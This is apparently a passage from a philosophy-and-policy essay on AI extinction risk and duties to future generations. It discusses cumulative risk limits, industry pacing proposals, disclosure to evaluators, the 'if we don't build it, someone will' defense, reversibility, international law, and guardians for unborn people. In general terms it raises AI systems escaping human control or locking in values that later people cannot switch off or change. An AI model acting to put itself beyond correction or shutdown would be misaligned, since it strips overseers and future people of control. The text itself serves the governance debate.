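Risks add up across companies as well as across releases. If five developers each kept their total risk of causing extinction to 2%, the chance that at least one of them caused it would be 9.6%, nearly as high as the risk of launching now in the example. A person who might die cares about her total chance of dying, whichever company is responsible. So any limit on acceptable risk should cover all developers together, including the models they use only internally.

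Such a limit would be strict. Suppose five companies each released four models a year for ten years. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 200 releases could carry a risk of only about one in 10,000.

People who maximise expected value would reject a fixed limit because they would rather weigh each release's risk against its benefits. D'Alessandro's objection that any threshold is arbitrary also applies. The more serious problem in practice is that nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance that an AI model will kill everyone. Regulators would therefore have to limit something they can observe, such as how capable models are or how fast they improve.

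OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have proposed shared limits on AI capability. Laboratories would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A shared cap would stop any one company from racing far ahead, but it would not limit the total risk, because ten companies just below the cap would be more dangerous than one.

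Amodei proposes moderating how fast capabilities advance across the industry, and making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

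In the launch-or-wait example, about 15 million people would die of ordinary causes during a 90-day wait. But if the wait lowered a 10% risk of extinction by even a fifth of a percentage point, it would still raise the expected number of people now alive who get the long good life.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

The contractualist and republican arguments both support a duty to disclose evidence of risk. People cannot accept or reject a risk they do not know about, and a company that keeps the evidence to itself has unchecked power over everyone it endangers.

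Amodei's principles would meet much of this duty. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to report serious incidents and give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety work. In the September essay, Amodei compared this access to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has since begun to work with such evaluators.

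Companies will resist disclosure to protect trade secrets, and people who worry about security will resist it because a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous. Amodei proposes sharing the most sensitive information only with evaluators or regulators. The public must then trust those evaluators, which is difficult if a company can stop them from publishing. Anthropic had that power over METR's review but did not use it.

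Future generations will also need evidence about the AI systems they inherit. Someone who wants to change or replace a system in 2150 will have to know how developers trained it, what they meant it to do and which failures they had already seen. Keeping good records would be a small burden for developers, and they could hardly give that person a good reason for destroying them.

The threat of lawsuits protects future generations much less, because a person harmed a century from now may find no company left to sue. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is necessary but insufficient.

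### Consent through politics

Even if individuals cannot each consent to a risk this large, people can still decide about it collectively. Häggström thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

American politics moved somewhat in that direction in 2026. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Even if a law passed, only American voters would have consented to it, and most of the people a launch would endanger live elsewhere.

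Voters also cannot choose a slower pace if nobody knows how to enforce one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for enforcing a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter. The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down, but the ability to do so is still worth having because the public needs it to have a choice.

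Some people doubt that the companies should take the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

Others think the public would choose badly. Supporters of handing authority to AI might prefer to leave the decision to whichever person or system is most likely to get it right. Anyone who thinks individuals must agree to the risks they bear will object that the majority cannot consent for the minority. A vote might entitle people alive now to risk their own lives, but no majority, however large, can waive the complaints of people later born into a locked-in world.

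### Keeping the way back open

Nobody knows what future generations will value, so developers should prefer steps that those generations can undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to copy. A government can let AI draft its budgets while keeping enough trained officials to do the work without it. OpenAI can still change its mind about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it might not have been able to reverse a harmful release.

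Developers and governments have a duty to choose the more reversible of two steps when both would do about as much good, and to accept some loss in return for reversibility when lock-in is a real danger. The duty doesn't forbid every irreversible act, since some people have reasons not to wait. People who are dying would say that waiting is irreversible for them, and someone who is confident that her own values are correct may want to make them permanent before a rival can do the same.

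### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers often defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a careful version of this defense from Anthropic. The company calls its work a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei adds that refusing to build the technology may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

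The argument depends on whether a careful company's launch makes its rival's launch less dangerous. Suppose a rival is certain to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a careful company could first launch one with an 8% chance. If the careful launch removes the danger from the rival's system, perhaps because the first system can contain the second, the total risk falls from 10% to 8%. If the rival's system stays as dangerous as before, the total risk rises to 17.2%. In this example, launching first makes people safer only if it has more than about a 78% chance of removing the danger from the rival's system.

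A developer must also avoid speeding up the race. Häggström recounts how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the good of humanity, how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could claim to be safer than the others, but it also added another competitor. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of setting a safety example for other companies to copy. He thinks this encourages them to copy the safety practices but also to hurry towards superintelligence.

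The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously accept. He thought this answer overlooks each person's special responsibility for his own actions. An engineer at a careful AI company is in much the same position, except that George could be fairly sure his refusal would not end the programme, whereas the AI race might slow if several leading companies stopped.

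Contractualists can reach a more definite answer by asking what a principle would permit. If a principle let anyone impose a grave risk that someone else would impose anyway, every company in a reckless industry could excuse itself by pointing to the others. The people they endanger could reasonably reject it. They would have much less reason to reject a principle that let a company take part only when its participation made them safer. A company relying on that principle would have to show that it met this condition, and it would have no excuse for going faster than it needed to, hiding evidence or opposing laws that would also bind its rivals.

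A company that builds only because others do should want a rule that stops everyone. Such a company faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Binding rules are the usual solution. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding rules because "all it takes is the defection of one company". Yet in November he also wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Someone who holds that view would build even without a rival, so they have to defend the risk on its merits.

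Governments use the same excuse about China. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on selling chips to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Governments have less excuse than companies because they can change the conditions that make companies race. They can impose rules on every company in their own country and negotiate with other governments.

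### Protection as a side effect

None of the main proposals from 2026 addresses future generations separately. The employees' statement does not mention them. Amodei's five principles, as Stanton lists them, concern risks to the public and to national security. OpenAI cited its safety standards as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR was assessing the danger from models that existed in July. Altman and Brockman come closest. According to Faisal, they would give up superintelligence rather than let it end "humanity's control over its own future". That phrase naturally includes future people, but it gives no guidance on what to do if their interests conflict with those of the living.

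This hardly matters for much of the danger, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the voters, officials and employees trying to prevent it. Measures that protect them also protect future generations.

Protecting living people also protects later generations only where their interests align. In one of Bostrom's models, a self-interested generation stops waiting to deploy advanced AI when the risk is still 21%. Some systems might also harm only later generations, and these would pass a risk assessment that covered only harm to today's public. Regulators could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to say whether people a hundred years from now could switch the system off, replace it or change its goals, and how.

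People who hold a strict person-affecting view would see no point in this requirement if the launch determines who will be alive in a hundred years, but those who accept Kumar's argument would consider it the minimum that developers owe.

### What international law requires

Governments have promised to consider future generations in the Declaration on Future Generations, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, they commit to harnessing the benefits of new and emerging technologies and mitigating the risks through effective, inclusive and equitable governance. The Declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much risk is too much or what should happen when benefits to the living endanger people born later.

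In an older and more direct text, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, declared in 1997 that present generations should make sure scientific and technological progress "does not harm life on Earth". Taken literally, this would rule out a 10% risk of extinction and probably a 2% risk too, but the declaration is not legally binding.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a binding duty to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which holds that governments should not delay action against a serious and possibly irreversible threat because the science is uncertain. They contend that this has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk. They then combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges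 states to take active steps against threats to life. If they are right, a government that leaves extinction risk to AI companies is already breaking the law. They also find that existing rules mostly don't address this risk. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people but does not directly address human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, so a government could deny that it creates a duty this strong. Even if the duty exists, it requires governments to regulate but does not specify how strictly. The principle is also hard to apply when caution leads to deaths. In the launch-or-wait example, the deaths during the wait are also irreversible, and they are much more certain than extinction. A defender of the principle can answer that extinction is worse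 in kind, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or repair it.

The right to life applies most clearly to people who are already alive, so on this argument too, later people get most of their protection because the living are in danger. A court would find it much harder to establish a violation if an AI system left everyone alive today unharmed but took away their great-grandchildren's political freedom.

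In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found one way to deal with harms that arrive later. It ruled that a climate law was partly unconstitutional because the law left so much of the cutting of emissions until after 2030 that it threatened the future freedom of the people who had brought the case, many of them young. Parliament tightened the law within months. The ruling relied on the rights of living people who could lose freedom later in their lives, and it did not give constitutional rights to people not yet born. A similar argument might work against an AI system that could lock in its values within a few decades, but not against one whose effects would take two centuries to appear.

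### Speaking for people not yet born

Future people cannot vote, protest or buy anything, so politicians and companies have little to gain by pleasing them. Barrett and Schmidt argue that the case for looking after the far future is stronger for institutions than for individuals. A private citizen may put her own family first, but we expect legislators to set aside such loyalties when making laws. A government is also far more likely than any individual to make a difference. Barrett and Schmidt mention reforms such as ombudspeople for the future, officials whose job is to speak for later generations.

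Several countries have created offices to represent future generations, with mixed results. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a Commission for Future Generations that could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. Parliament let it lapse after the first commissioner's term ended. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but within a few years it reduced the role to a deputy of the general ombudsman, with weaker powers.

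Wales has kept its commissioner, who works under a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider long-term wellbeing. She can review their decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport. A planning inspector had recommended building it, but the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. The First Minister cited the cost and the environmental damage. Howe may have influenced him, but he might have made the same decision without her.

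The best evidence that a spokesperson can change a decision comes from a laboratory experiment. The economists Yoshio Kamijo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo, with colleagues in Japan, had groups of three choose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. When one member was asked to speak for the later groups, about 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with fewer than 30% otherwise. The sums were small and no lives were at stake, but the result suggests that people share more when someone is assigned to remind them of those who come later.

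Giving real power to a representative of future generations raises a serious democratic objection. The people she represents cannot choose, correct or dismiss her. Nobody knows what they will want, so she could present her own politics as theirs. In a decision about AI, she might delay a treatment that dying people need, for the sake of people who may never exist.

The first part of the objection applies equally to everyone else involved. Future people did not elect today's parliaments either, let alone the executives who decide when to train and release new models. An elected parliament could at least appoint the guardian, limit her term and require her to publish her reasons. Like a defence lawyer, she would then need no votes, because she would argue one side and not decide the outcome.

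The comparison also shows that a guardian for later people should not have a veto. In the launch-or-wait example she would always tell developers to wait, and such a partisan should not be able to block a decision that could lead to 1.24 billion deaths. She could reasonably have the right to see the evidence, demand a public answer and delay a launch for a fixed period, perhaps the 90 days that Amodei suggests for other purposes. Israel's experience suggests that politicians may abolish even a modest power of delay once it becomes a nuisance, so a law creating one should be harder to repeal than an ordinary statute.

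The case for a veto is stronger when a decision would take away later people's power to govern themselves. An elected majority has authority partly because the next majority can reverse its decisions. Winning an election does not entitle a majority to abolish elections, and constitutional courts, whose judges are also usually unelected, already prevent this in some countries. A guardian or court that could block only irreversible transfers of power to an AI system, or to the people who control one, would prevent one generation of voters from ending democracy for later ones.

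Philosophers who deny that possible people have complaints could accept a guardian who would speak for whoever is alive later but have no authority to demand that anyone be born.
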